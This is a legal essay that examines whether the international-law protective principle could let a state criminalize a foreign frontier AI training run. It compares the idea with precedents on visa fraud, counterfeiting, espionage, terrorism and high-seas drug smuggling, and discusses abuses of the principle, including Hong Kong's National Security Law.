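# Whether catastrophic AI risk could justify jurisdiction under the protective principle

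## The protective principle and the claim to be judged

The protective principle of international law lets a state apply its criminal law to foreigners acting abroad when their conduct threatens the state's security or one of a limited class of interests essential to it. Governments have mostly used it against people such as spies, banknote forgers and visa applicants who lie to a consul. A government that fears catastrophic damage from a very capable AI model might also want to criminalize training that model, even by foreigners abroad. The literature on the principle does not seem to address such a case. Any application to AI training, including the one below, is therefore an inference from the general law, with no court ruling or treaty to support it.

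### Making law and enforcing it

Lawyers split jurisdiction into separate powers. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's authority to make its law apply to given people or conduct. Enforcement jurisdiction is its authority to arrest, seize or compel. (A court's authority to hear a case makes a further category, but it matters little here.)

Prescriptive jurisdiction can cross borders. Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law* (2023) explains that a state may, for example, legislate for its own nationals abroad or for foreign conduct that threatens its security. Enforcement is subject to a strict rule, set out in Dodge's *The Customary International Law of Jurisdiction in the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law* (2018), that no state may enforce its law on another state's territory without that state's consent. Sending police officers abroad without consent to make an arrest, or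 even to investigate, infringes the other state's sovereignty, according to the American Society of International Law's handbook for judges, *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014).

A government can therefore have the right to make an act a crime but no lawful way to arrest the person who committed it. The protective principle covers only the right to make the law. If officials successfully invoke it, they have a valid statute and perhaps a valid indictment, but they must still either wait for the defendant to travel or persuade another government to hand the defendant over.

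### The five bases

No general treaty governs prescriptive jurisdiction. The rules are customary, which means that lawyers infer them from what states do and accept as law. In 1935 a group of American scholars went through the world's criminal codes for Harvard Research's *Jurisdiction with Respect to Crime* (1935), a draft treaty, and found that states claimed jurisdiction on five bases. Textbooks still use the list:

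- Territoriality: the conduct takes place in the state or, on a wider view, has effects there.
- Nationality: the person who acts is a national of the state.
- Passive personality: the victim is a national of the state.
- Universality: the crime is one of the few, such as piracy or genocide, that any state may punish whoever commits it.
- Protection: the conduct threatens the state itself.

The Harvard scholars considered some of these grounds more secure than others. They called territoriality fundamental everywhere. They described protection as "claimed by most States, regarded with misgivings in a few", and as a supplement to the main grounds. The misgivings seem to have faded since. Resar (2025), in *Self-Protection in World Society*, quotes James Crawford, who writes in a standard textbook that nearly all states now claim jurisdiction over foreigners whose acts abroad affect the state's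 security. Governments still disagree about which interests and offences the principle covers.

### What the protective principle covers

The wording that lawyers now usually start from is American. Section 412 of the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, recognises a state's authority over certain conduct abroad by people who are not its nationals. The conduct must be "directed against" the security of the state or "a limited class of other fundamental state interests". The section, which H2O's *Protective Principle*, a page in an open legal casebook, reproduces, goes on to give examples:

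- espionage
- some acts of terrorism
- the murder of government officials
- counterfeiting the state's seal or its money
- forging official documents
- perjury before a consul
- conspiring to break immigration or customs law

The words "such as" introduce the list, so it is not exhaustive. The American Law Institute's summary is decent evidence of the law, though the Institute is a private body and the summary binds no government. Dodge, who helped draft the part on jurisdiction, reports that the drafters cited the practice of more than 50 other countries and took advice from both foreign and American lawyers.

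Ryngaert describes the protective principle as giving a state jurisdiction over acts abroad that threaten its sovereignty, political independence or governmental functioning, even if they have no direct effects in its territory. For example, someone who forges a country's banknotes abroad commits the offence before any of the notes enter that country.

The act also does not have to be a crime where it took place. Article 7 of the Harvard draft, on the security of the state, has no such requirement, although Article 10 imposes one for ordinary crimes that foreigners commit in another country. The requirement would leave the principle with little use, since countries seldom punish people for spying on other countries. Article 7 does make an exception for acts done in exercise of a liberty that the local law guarantees, which is narrower than an exception for everything the local law allows.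 A country with no rule against large training runs permits them, but on an ordinary reading it has not guaranteed anyone a liberty to carry them out. The draft never became law, and whether its exception should limit the principle today is a question to settle when choosing a test.

The last peculiarity is the most contentious. Many lawyers hold that each state decides for itself what its essential interests are. Ryngaert concludes that international law in essence leaves the definition of national security to states, as part of their sovereignty, and does not as such limit the kinds of threat on which they may rely. Resar accepts that some practice and scholarship support this view. She counts it among the features that governments have used to stretch the principle, along with the vagueness of "protection" and the lack of any need to show effects. Complete discretion is hard to reconcile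 with the text of section 412, because a class of interests that any government can enlarge at will is not "limited" in any useful sense. A government that claimed the final say on whether AI threatens its essential interests would find respectable support, but it could not treat the point as settled.

According to Ryngaert, most observers would extend the protective principle beyond criminal law to administrative rules that a state adopts for its security, such as sanctions regulations. A state worried about foreign AI training could in theory start with a licensing rule or a sanctions order, but it would need the same jurisdictional argument as for a criminal statute.

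### Why the law allows it

The usual justification for the protective principle is a loose analogy with self-defence. Resar traces the analogy to Napoleonic France, the first country to write protective jurisdiction into its criminal code, whose lawyers defended such jurisdiction as *légitime défense*. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves a state's right to use force in self-defence, sometimes on another state's territory. If a grave enough threat can justify sending soldiers, the argument goes, it should also justify a statute, which intrudes far less.

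The analogy is limited. The right of self-defence under the Charter arises from an armed attack and lasts no longer than the need for it, whereas a criminal statute applies to everyone, indefinitely, and mostly punishes past conduct. The comparison does support the idea that survival is a special kind of interest, one that can sometimes outweigh another country's control over its own territory.

A League of Nations committee of experts gave a different reason, which fits AI better. In a passage that Resar quotes from *Criminal Competence of States in Respect of Offences Committed Outside Their Territory* (1926), the committee argued that a state cannot "abandon to another" the job of punishing acts that could injure its essential interests. Resar also cites the legal scholar Harold Maier, who explained that without the principle, every state would be at the mercy of anyone acting in a country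 whose government had no interest of its own in stopping them.

In the classic cases, the host government often lacks such an interest, because a country loses little when someone on its soil forges a rival's passports. A government that hosts AI training has more at stake, since a catastrophe from an AI system would probably hurt its own country too, and perhaps first. That gives it a reason to be careful and weakens the case for letting other states step in. But the host also collects the revenue and the strategic advantage while foreigners bear part of the risk, so it may well settle for less care than they would want. The League committee's argument therefore still applies in a weaker form, in which other states can complain that the host has misjudged the danger or counted only its own losses.

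This protection also reduces the host state's control over what is lawful at home, and it exposes individuals to punishment under laws they had no part in making and may never have heard of. J. L. Brierly, a British international lawyer writing in 1928, found it intolerable that a person might be subject to the laws of every state, everywhere and at all times.

### *Lotus* and the genuine connection

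Brierly was writing about the *Lotus* case, where most accounts of prescriptive jurisdiction begin. On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas in the Aegean. The collier sank and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, and a court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a small fine. France objected that only French courts could try him, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

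Jeutner (2025), in *The Aesthetic Authority of Law*, reprints the judgment of September 1927 with its list of twelve judges. They divided six against six, and the president, Max Huber, settled the case for Turkey with a casting vote. (Resar gives the result as seven to six, which counts Huber twice.)

France had argued that Turkey must point to a rule allowing the prosecution. Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it, and the Court agreed. It held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without a rule that permits it, but has wide discretion on its own territory to apply its law to acts abroad. The Court then decided the case on the narrower ground that the deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship, which it treated like Turkish territory for this purpose. *Lotus* is thus a case about effects, and the Court never had to rule on the protective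 principle. It did mention that even supporters of strict territorial jurisdiction accepted an exception for crimes against public safety.

States later reversed the outcome for collisions. Serdy (2026), who defends the judgment, lists three treaties, from 1952, 1958 and 1982, that reserve such prosecutions to the ship's flag state or the accused's own country. According to Opinio Juris' *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* (2018), a post on an international law blog, practice has also moved away from the Court's broader statement in *Lotus* and now requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it wants to regulate. Section 407 of the Restatement (Fourth) adopts that rule. The familiar bases are the usual ways of showing a genuine connection, though Resar notes that exactly how they relate to the general requirement remains unsettled. Jurisdiction over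 ships and aircraft, for instance, is undisputed but fits none of them neatly.

The change matters a great deal for AI because it moves the burden of argument. Nobody can yet cite a settled practice of states prosecuting, or refusing to prosecute, foreigners for training a model abroad. Under the broad reading of *Lotus*, this lack of practice favors the prosecuting government, because its opponent has to find a prohibition and there is none. Under the modern rule, the government has to show a link between itself and the training run, with no established line of cases to rely on. A legal adviser who rested the claim on *Lotus* alone would be relying on a part of the judgment that states no longer follow.

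### Before the harm and after it

A government hardly needs the protective principle once an AI system has done damage inside its country. If a model trained abroad shuts down a hospital network there, the injury occurs on the state's own soil. Section 409 of the Restatement (Fourth), as reproduced in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, sets out the effects doctrine, which recognises jurisdiction over conduct that "has a substantial effect within its territory". Prosecutors would still have to prove who caused the damage, but they would not have to argue that it threatened the state's essential interests.

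Section 409 provides little basis for jurisdiction before any damage occurs, because it covers conduct that has an effect. The older *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (1987) also included conduct that "is intended to have" a substantial effect. That wording would cover a foreign plot that the police broke up in time, but not a company that hopes its model will be safe and profitable. Article 3 of the Harvard draft has the same limitation, because it covers attempts made abroad to commit a crime inside the state, and an attempt ordinarily requires intent to commit the crime.

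Almost anything a powerful country or company does makes others spend money on precautions, so a government would have a weak argument that the run already has effects because the government must spend money today on defending itself. Ryngaert warns that if the slightest territorial impact were enough, territorial jurisdiction would make all the other bases of jurisdiction redundant.

That leaves the protective principle with a fairly specific use, in the period after a dangerous run begins and before it causes any harm. Stopping the run then could still help prevent a catastrophe, which a trial afterward could not do. But the government would have to rely on a prediction of injury, so much of its case would depend on the evidence for that prediction.

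### A training run abroad

A frontier training run is the computation that produces an AI model at or beyond the current limit of capability. Many thousands of processors adjust the model's internal numbers over weeks or months until it performs well. "Catastrophic risk" means a real chance that the resulting system, through misuse or because its developers lose control of it, kills people on a mass scale or leaves a government unable to function.

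In a hypothetical case, a developer has its staff, owners and data centre in one country, the host state. None of the staff or owners is a national of a second country, the claimant state, and the company does no business there. The developer begins a six-month training run of 10^27 arithmetic operations, which the host state's law permits. If each chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, an assumed figure, the run needs about 160,000 chips. The claimant state already has a statute that makes such a run a crime anywhere in the world. Its prosecutors charge the company's managers during the run, before the model has harmed anyone.

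Real developers are seldom so isolated, since most will have foreign customers, investors or employees. Any of those ties might give the claimant state an easier argument, so the example leaves them out and the claim rests on the protective principle alone. Territoriality fails because the conduct and all its present effects are outside the claimant state. The managers are not its nationals, and none of its nationals has been harmed. No one lists training a model among the crimes subject to universal jurisdiction.

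Even the protective principle fits awkwardly, because of the words "directed against" in section 412. Unlike a spy, the developer has not chosen a state to target, and its run threatens the claimant state much as it threatens every other country, including the host. The claimant state's lawyers would have to argue that knowingly exposing a state to a grave danger is enough, or that a sufficiently grave threat creates a genuine connection whatever the developer intended. Either argument would give nearly every government in the world the same jurisdiction over the same data centre. The claim would then start to resemble universal jurisdiction, which rests on the gravity of the crime and which states have accepted for only a handful of offences.

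## Finding precedents in counterfeiting, immigration fraud, drug smuggling and espionage

No court seems to have decided whether a threat that falls on every country alike can justify jurisdiction under the protective principle. A legal adviser therefore has to look at how governments have used the principle and ask what made each use acceptable. Most of the detailed judgments are American, largely from the federal courts of appeals, known as circuits, which each cover a group of U.S. states and sometimes disagree. Customary international law depends on what many countries accept, so an American ruling is weaker evidence of that law than its wording may suggest, and its facts are often more useful than its result.

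### Lying to a consul

The clearest reasoning comes from visa fraud cases. In the Ninth Circuit case *Rocha v. United States* (1961), six foreigners went through sham marriages with American women to get visas outside the immigration quota. They swore to the marriages before American consular officers in Mexico and elsewhere, and the authorities arrested them after they entered the United States. The men argued that an American court could not try a foreigner for a false oath sworn abroad.

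Judge James Carter had already rejected that argument at the trial stage, in the Southern District of California's *United States v. Rodriguez* (1960). He based jurisdiction on territory when conduct abroad injures private people inside the country, and on the protective principle when it injures the government, wherever the act took place and whoever committed it. This distinction makes a claim about AI harder to support, because the victims of a catastrophe would mostly be private people. The claimant state would have to show that the government itself was also in danger.

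The Ninth Circuit agreed that a state must be able to "protect itself from those who attack its sovereignty", but it also relied on the harm the men had done in the United States by entering it, which is territorial reasoning. Because the ruling rests partly on harm already done, it gives little help to a government that wants to act before harm occurs.

In *United States v. Pizzarusso* (1968), the Second Circuit held that the protective principle requires only a "potentially adverse effect" on security or governmental functions, and criticised the Ninth Circuit for looking for an actual one. Jean Pizzarusso, a Canadian, applied for an immigrant visa at the American consulate in Montreal in 1965 and lied under oath about where she had lived, her visits to the United States and her arrest record. She used the visa to enter the country, but the court treated her entry as irrelevant because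 she had completed the crime when she swore the oath in Montreal.

In *United States v. Khalje* (1981), the consulate had not issued a visa, so the defendant argued that lying to obtain one had no adverse effect inside the United States. The Second Circuit upheld jurisdiction because potential harm was enough.

By then this use of the principle had a long history. American statutes on perjury by foreigners in consulates go back to 1856. The Second Circuit found only one court that had refused jurisdiction over a charge like Pizzarusso's, in a 1955 case. The judge in that case later presided over her trial and had apparently changed his mind.

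*Khalje* is the most useful of these rulings to a state that wants to act before a model has hurt anyone. The visa cases also weaken a defence that a developer would probably raise, that it bears the claimant state no ill will. Pizzarusso presumably bore the United States none either, since she wanted to live there. But she knew that her statements were false, and she made them to an American official in a procedure that exists only so that the United States can decide whom to admit. The judges called such a lie "an affront to the very sovereignty" of the country. They focused on how closely the act touched a function of government and never asked how much damage one dishonest applicant could do. A claim against a foreign training run would have to rest instead on very grave possible harm, without any contact between the developer and the claimant state's officials.

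### Banknotes, secrets and officials

Counterfeiting is probably the least controversial use of the principle. The American Society of International Law lists section 470 of the United States criminal code, which covers people who counterfeit outside the country, among the statutes that rely on it. Only a state can issue its own currency, so forging the notes interferes with a government function wherever it happens. Forgers usually want money and have no hostility toward the state, but like visa applicants who lie, they choose that state's documents and know that the documents are false.

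Counterfeiters also break the law almost everywhere. The parties to the International Convention for the Suppression of Counterfeiting Currency, signed at Geneva in 1929, agreed to punish the forging of foreign money as well as their own. The country where a forger works can therefore often charge him itself, and a prosecution by the country whose notes he copied does not override local policy. But if a developer's training run is lawful in the host state, a foreign prosecution would punish something that the host has chosen to permit.

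Espionage is closer to the case of a lawful training run, because the country where the spy works may well approve of the spying and may even be paying him. The American Society of International Law includes the American espionage statutes in the same list, and few would dispute that a state may punish foreigners who steal its secrets from abroad. Espionage therefore shows that the protective principle can apply against the wishes of another government, as a claim against a lawful training run would require. However, a spy knowingly targets one state's secrets, and his conduct has no ordinary commercial purpose that the other government could defend in public.

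Attacks on officials and terrorism most resemble an AI catastrophe in the harm they cause, since many people may die. They also depend most heavily on intent. In *United States v. Benitez* (1984), the Eleventh Circuit upheld a foreigner's conviction for attempting to murder Drug Enforcement Administration agents abroad. The American Society of International Law cites that ruling as consistent with the protective principle, and the Second Circuit's *United States v. Yousef* (2003) as a more recent discussion. Ramzi Yousef and his associates had plotted to blow up about a dozen American airliners over the Pacific, hoping to change American policy toward Israel.

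The plotters meant to coerce a government by killing the passengers on those planes. That purpose connects the killing to the state, even though the passengers would have been private people and the case might look territorial or personal under Judge Carter's distinction. A company that trains a model for profit has no such purpose, even if the model might one day kill as many people. If a group trained a model to attack a particular country, the terrorism cases would be a good precedent, although prosecutors would hardly need an offence of dangerous training to charge the group.

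### Drug smuggling on the high seas

American courts stretched the principle furthest in prosecutions of foreign drug smugglers. For most of the 1980s the main statute was the Marijuana on the High Seas Act of 1980. It covered foreigners on foreign ships within American "customs waters". An arrangement with a ship's flag state (the country where it is registered) could extend those waters to the sea around that ship. Congress later replaced the Act with the broader Maritime Drug Law Enforcement Act.

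In *United States v. James-Robinson* (1981), a case in the Southern District of Florida, the government argued that the protective principle allowed it to arrest foreigners carrying drugs on stateless ships anywhere in the world, even with no link to the United States. A year later, in *United States v. Marino-Garcia*, the Eleventh Circuit accepted that the Act reached all stateless ships on the high seas. The Coast Guard had found the ship in that case 300 miles from Florida, carrying about 57,000 pounds of marijuana, and there was no evidence that the cargo was bound for the United States.

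The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Romero-Galue* (1985) extended the argument to foreign-flagged ships. In January 1984 a Coast Guard cutter found a Panamanian shrimp boat, the *El Don*, drifting in the Caribbean hundreds of miles from the United States, with more than four and a half tons of marijuana in the hold. The trial court dismissed the charges because the boat was so far away. The appeal judges revived them and sent the case back so that prosecutors could try to prove an arrangement with Panama. They added that the United States could have prosecuted under the protective principle even without such an arrangement. In a footnote they named customs and public health as the interests at stake.

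The Eleventh Circuit decided *United States v. Gonzalez* later in 1985. The Coast Guard had stopped a Honduran ship, the *Rosangel*, about 125 miles east of Fort Lauderdale and found 114 bales of marijuana. Officers telephoned the Honduran government, which said it did not object to a prosecution. The judges repeated that the protective principle requires no proof of an actual or intended effect inside the United States. They also explained that Congress had wanted to use the principle because prosecutors often could not prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a ship was headed for the United States.

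That explanation should worry anyone who cares about the limits of the principle. In the visa cases it was clear which government the defendant had deceived, but in the drug cases the principle let prosecutors avoid proving that the cargo was connected to their country. A government that struggled to prove that a foreign training run was dangerous might be tempted to use the principle to avoid having to prove it.

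The judges' remarks about acting without consent also carry limited weight, because the flag state had not objected in either case. In *Gonzalez* they said that Congress required consent as a courtesy to other countries, not because international law demanded it. Yet they cited Honduras's consent as evidence that reasonable nations accepted the American claim. A country's consent for one ship is poor evidence that it would accept the same prosecution if it had objected.

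*1st Circuit Upholds Marijuana Conviction in High Seas Search* (Zagaris, 1988) reports that the First Circuit discussed the protective principle at length in *United States v. Robinson* (1988) but refrained from ruling on its use. The court discussed it again in *United States v. Vilches-Navarrete* (2008), which the American Society of International Law cites for its discussion of the principle and jurisdiction over a ship at sea. A later First Circuit panel read the court's precedents as allowing the prosecution "even of foreigners on foreign vessels" and said that only the full court could reconsider them. That passage shows how far the circuit had gone, but an adviser would need to check what the full court has done since before citing it as current law.

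The Third Circuit's *United States v. Martinez-Hidalgo* (1993) is often grouped with these cases but rests on another ground. A jury had convicted a Colombian of possessing cocaine on the high seas with intent to distribute it. Colombia had disclaimed the ship, and the drugs were probably heading for Puerto Rico or St. Croix, both American territory. The court held that Congress had shown that it intended to override any requirement in international law for a link with the United States. That intent determines what an American court must do, but it is not evidence of what international law permits, and a foreign government would have no reason to respect it.

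The Third Circuit applied its reasoning again in *United States v. Perez-Oviedo* (2002), this time to a ship with a flag. A British warship with a US Coast Guard team aboard had stopped the *Adriatik*, a Panamanian vessel carrying more than two tons of cocaine from Colombia to Canada. Panama agreed to the search, and the judges then considered both the Canadian destination and the lack of a link to the United States "wholly irrelevant". The captain received a ten-year sentence.

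### The Ninth Circuit's demand for a link

The Ninth Circuit disagreed. In *United States v. Davis* (1990), it required a link, or "nexus", with the United States before prosecutors could use the Maritime Drug Law Enforcement Act against people on a foreign-registered ship. The Third Circuit describes *Klimavicius-Viloria* (1998) as requiring the government to prove that the conduct will have an effect in the United States. The nexus requirement does not cover stateless ships. In *U.S. v. Caicedo* (1995), the Ninth Circuit treated the usual limits on jurisdiction over foreign vessels as inapplicable to them.

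These judges accepted the protective principle. In *Davis* the Ninth Circuit cited *United States v. Peterson* (1987), an opinion by the future Supreme Court justice Anthony Kennedy, to support its view that the principle justified applying an American drug statute abroad. The judges required a link to the United States because the American Constitution guarantees due process, which protects defendants from arbitrary or unfair prosecution. That requirement therefore does not bind other countries, but the concern behind it, that a state should not punish people who have nothing to do with it, is not unique to American law.

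The isolated developer in the earlier example would probably win under the Ninth Circuit's rule. Its managers have no dealings with the claimant state, whose prosecutors could say only that the run might have an effect there. Proving that it *will* is much harder. Prosecutors would avoid that problem in a circuit that requires no link, but those circuits' rulings depend on facts that the training case lacks. The Third Circuit names the First, Second and Fifth Circuits among those that reject the Ninth's rule, and in the cases it cites from the Second and Fifth, the flag state had consented. More recently, the U.S. government (2020) argued in an appeal brief that applying American law to a foreign ship complied with the protective principle, but there too the flag state had agreed to the boardings.

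A data centre is also within a state's territory, unlike a ship on the high seas, and that state's government has full authority over it. If that government agreed that the run was too dangerous, it could stop it. The claimant state needs the protective principle only when the host refuses, and the drug cases contain a few confident remarks about that situation but no example of it.

### Whether the drug trade threatens a state

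Resar names drug trafficking as one of the uses that have extended the principle beyond grave crimes such as espionage and terrorism. In a later appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, a defendant named Garcia put the objection more bluntly, arguing that drug smuggling is private conduct and that the protective principle itself requires a link between the offence and the United States.

The objection is strong. A drug smuggler sells to private buyers and generally hopes the government will not notice him. The damage falls on users' health and their neighbours' safety. Governments spend a great deal on police and hospitals as a result, but they also do so because of theft and drunk driving. If that burden were enough to justify jurisdiction, the protective principle would cover most of the criminal code, and every country could prosecute ordinary crimes committed in any other.

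The customs interest mentioned in *Romero-Galue* is a better argument, because collecting duties and controlling what enters the country are functions of government, and section 412 of the Restatement (Fourth) includes conspiracies to violate customs laws. But it applies only if someone intends to bring the cargo into the United States, so it would not cover two tons of cocaine bound for Canada. A defender of the drug cases could reply that large trafficking organisations corrupt officials and can make parts of a country ungovernable. That is true of some organisations in some countries, and a court could ask for evidence of it. The judges in the American cases instead accepted a general finding by Congress and applied it to the crew in each case.

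This objection applies only partly to frontier AI training. One shipment of marijuana could not bring down the United States, but the argument for criminalizing a dangerous training run is that a single run might leave a government unable to function. If that were proved, the threat to the state would be more direct than any in the drug cases. Otherwise, the developer would be much like the smuggler, a private business whose products may do harm in another country.

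*Gonzalez* also relied on *Church v. Hubbart* (1804), in which Chief Justice John Marshall considered how far from its coast a state may seize smugglers. He thought this power had to be restrained in the English Channel, which was full of lawful trade, but could extend further off parts of South America, where ships seldom came except to trade illegally. Data centres are more like the Channel, because nearly all the computing in them is lawful and valuable. A rule broad enough to catch every dangerous run would also interfere with much harmless work.

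### "Generally recognized as a crime"

The Restatement (Second) of Foreign Relations Law, which the American Law Institute published in 1965, gave the courts another reason for confidence about drugs. Section 33 allowed a state to punish conduct abroad that threatened its security or the operation of its governmental functions, provided the conduct was "generally recognized as a crime" in countries with reasonably developed legal systems. Under the official comment, which the Eleventh Circuit quotes in *Gonzalez*, a potentially adverse effect is enough. The two parts of the rule seem to balance each other, because a state could punish people before they had done any harm, but only for conduct that most countries already condemned.

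The courts did little to test the condition. In *Pizzarusso*, the Second Circuit quoted the section but did not examine how other countries treat lies told to consuls. In *Gonzalez*, the court understood Congress to have found that drug distribution met the condition, and noted that the defendants did not dispute the finding. Neither court surveyed foreign law, presumably because both thought the answer was obvious.

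The condition mattered more when courts answered complaints of unfairness. The crew of the *Rosangel* argued that they could not have known that American law would apply to them, since it applied only after Honduras consented. The judges replied that people who set out with a hold full of drugs know that they are breaking the law of every reasonably developed legal system, and take the risk that their government will let another prosecute them. In *Martinez-Hidalgo* the Third Circuit likewise saw nothing fundamentally unfair in punishing a trade that law-abiding nations universally condemn. This reasoning would not apply to the managers of a training run that complies with the host state's law. They might know that a foreign statute existed, but they would have no reason to think the whole world treats what they were doing as criminal.

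The condition must be that most countries would punish the same kind of conduct if it were done to them. If the act had to be a crime where it took place, the principle could hardly apply to spies. A claimant state would therefore not need to show that a training run broke the host country's law, but it would need to show that most countries treat very large or dangerous training runs as crimes, which they currently do not.

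Section 412, as H2O reproduces it, omits the condition, so a claimant state could argue that it no longer applies. The host state could answer that nearly all the section's examples are acts any government would punish if it were the target, so the list still implies the condition. Both arguments are reasonable, but without the condition very little would prevent a government from inventing a crime and enforcing it against the rest of the world.

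### Comparing the precedents

Five questions recur in these cases: whether the act was aimed at the state, whether the defendant acted with intent, whether the act harmed a government function, whether most legal systems treat the conduct as a crime, and whether potential harm is enough for jurisdiction. An act is aimed at the state if it targets the state's own documents, secrets or officials, or tries to coerce its government. Intent means that the defendant knew the facts that made the act wrongful, or meant to cause the harm. No court has considered all five questions together, so the scores below are inferences from the facts and reasoning above.

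| Precedent | Aimed at the state | Intent | Harm to a government function | Crime in most legal systems | Potential harm enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeiting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visa fraud in *Rocha* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear: the men had entered |
| Visa fraud in *Pizzarusso* and *Khalje* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though assumed | Yes |
| Espionage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, when done to the punishing state | Yes |
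| Attacks in *Benitez* and *Yousef* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for attempts and plots |
| Drugs in *Romero-Galue*, *Gonzalez* and *Vilches-Navarrete* | No | To distribute drugs | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Drugs in *Martinez-Hidalgo* | Not required | To distribute drugs | Not required | Yes | Not decided: Congress overrode any limit |
| Frontier training run | Usually no | Usually no | Only if the feared outcome occurs | No | Yes, by analogy with *Pizzarusso* |

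The last column supports the claimant state's best argument. If a lie that never produced a visa was dangerous enough in *Khalje*, a state should not have to wait for an AI system to do damage before it can legislate. But the defendant in *Khalje* had already wronged the United States, and the only open question was whether the lie would have any effect. With a training run, the claimant state has to rely on the prediction of harm to show both that the act is wrongful and that it concerns that state at all.

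The developer's case usually lacks the aim, the intent and the recognised crime, though the facts could change some of this. Managers who carried on with a run after reading a credible warning from their own safety staff would be closer to having intent than managers who sincerely believed the run was harmless. Even the warned managers, however, would not be aiming at anyone.

The drug cases are the closest precedents in structure because they involved private businesses that endangered a state without setting out to attack it. They are also the most disputed, and they concerned conduct that was criminal nearly everywhere, whereas dangerous AI training runs are not. A state claiming jurisdiction cannot change the developer's motives, but it could ban dangerous runs at home and persuade a good number of other countries to do the same. That would supply the widespread criminalization that courts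 relied on when they extended the protective principle to drugs.

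## Recognising abuse of the principle

If many countries banned dangerous training runs, a prosecution would look less like one government's invention, but the prosecutor might still have other motives. Since at least 1890, governments have used the protective principle to punish speech, trade and sex, usually by describing conduct they disliked as a threat to the state. A government that wanted to cripple a foreign competitor in AI would probably use the same language as one that sincerely feared a catastrophe, so an adviser needs a way to tell them apart.

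### Sedition, race and friendly states

In 1890 Germany convicted a Frenchman of sedition for shouting "Vive la France" in France. According to Resar, part of the reasoning was that people in Germany could hear him. After the First World War, French courts convicted foreigners of "correspondence" with the enemy for merely supporting their own governments, from their own countries, during the war. Italy's 1930 penal code covered speech anywhere in the world that injured Italy's interests. By 1935 the Harvard scholars were worried that governments were using protective jurisdiction against individual liberty.

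In the worst known example, a court in Nazi Germany convicted a Jewish foreigner of having sex in Czechoslovakia with a German woman, on the ground that this threatened the "racial purity of the German nation". Some years later, Czechoslovakia convicted an American who had promoted democratic values as a broadcaster for Radio Free Europe, an American-funded station. Resar points out that prosecutors relying on the protective principle in such a case would not have to show that anyone in the country could receive the broadcast.

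In making the Nazi claim, the court reasoned much as a court would in a counterfeiting case. It named an interest, treated it as essential and found that an act abroad had injured it. The interest was monstrous, but if every government may define its own essential interests, other governments have no jurisdictional reason to reject the claim.

During the Cold War, communist governments also claimed jurisdiction to protect one another. The Soviet Union asserted it over any activity that it considered harmful to the security of other communist states. West Germany made a narrower claim. In 1958 Bavaria's Supreme Court affirmed the conviction of someone who, while abroad, had disclosed secrets about the allied troops based in West Germany. Resar quotes the legal scholar Michael Akehurst, who explained that both claims rest on the theory that allies' interests are so united that a threat to one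 threatens them all.

The Bavarian decision is easier to defend because the forces were in West Germany and helped protect it. The Soviet claim required no such link and could cover any state Moscow considered a friend.

An adviser should be suspicious when a government claims jurisdiction over AI development on the basis of its allies' security. If a training run really threatens every country, each ally can rely on the danger to itself. A government that relies on an ally's security instead may be protecting something narrower, such as that ally's lead in the market. Parallel charges in several allied countries would also expose the developer's staff to arrest in more places, without adding any evidence that the run is dangerous.

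### Article 38 of Hong Kong's National Security Law

The Standing Committee of China's legislature passed the Hong Kong National Security Law on 30 June 2020, a year after mass protests in the city. The law creates four groups of offences (secession, subversion, terrorist activities and collusion with foreign forces), with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Article 37 applies it to Hong Kong's permanent residents and companies when they act abroad. Article 38 applies it to offences against Hong Kong committed "from outside of the Region by a person who is not a permanent resident". It does not require the person to have visited Hong Kong or to have any other tie to it.

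Chinese officials rely openly on the protective principle. CGTN's *China refutes calling HK national security law 'long-arm jurisdiction'* (2020) reports a foreign ministry spokesperson arguing that Article 38 follows a practice long common in other countries, including the United States. In *Speech by SJ at “Unpacking Hong Kong’s National Security Law” Webinar* (2020), Teresa Cheng, then Hong Kong's Secretary for Justice, quoted the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, which gives a foreign threat to national security as an example of what the principle covers. She also argued that the four offences resemble those in British, Canadian, American and Australian law, and that prosecutors must prove intent.

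The government repeated the argument in 2023, after foreign criticism of its first rewards for the capture of exiles. In *The jurisdiction of Hong Kong National Security Law accords with international norms*, the Hong Kong Department of Justice lists foreign laws that it considers comparable, including American terrorism offences, Australian and Canadian espionage offences and the German offence of stealing state secrets. It accuses the critics of "double standards and sophistry".

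Much of this defence is sound, since the protective principle reaches foreigners abroad without proof of effects or a matching local offence. Secession and subversion threaten a state's existence far more directly than a boat carrying marijuana does. Article 38 is also limited to offences "committed against" Hong Kong, which is close to the "directed against" of section 412. Most AI statutes could not accurately be described as limited in this way.

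The foreign comparisons are less convincing. One of Cheng's American examples, the Logan Act, rests on nationality, since by her own description it restricts American citizens' dealings with foreign governments. Another, a statute on foreign intelligence surveillance, concerns gathering information about foreigners, not punishing them. She says that the International Court of Justice has recognised the principle, but her footnote cites a separate opinion by the Court's president, Gilbert Guillaume, not the judgment. The Department of Justice's list is better because it shows that other countries apply security laws to foreigners abroad. But it mainly covers spying and terrorism, whereas critics of Article 38 object mostly to punishing peaceful advocacy.

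A scholar quoted in China Daily links Article 38 of Hong Kong's national security law to Article 8 of China's Criminal Law, which covers crimes by foreigners abroad. But Article 38 lacks Article 8's exemption for conduct that is not punishable where it took place. Bing Ling, a professor of Chinese law at the University of Sydney, said in the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong national security law’s long-arm jurisdiction ‘extraordinary and chilling’* that the security law appeared to go further than both the international principle and mainland law.

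### Warrants and convictions

A month after the law took effect, Samuel Chu, an American citizen in Los Angeles, learned that Hong Kong had issued a warrant for his arrest. He had not visited Hong Kong since 2019, before the law existed, and according to Resar he was not sure how he had broken it.

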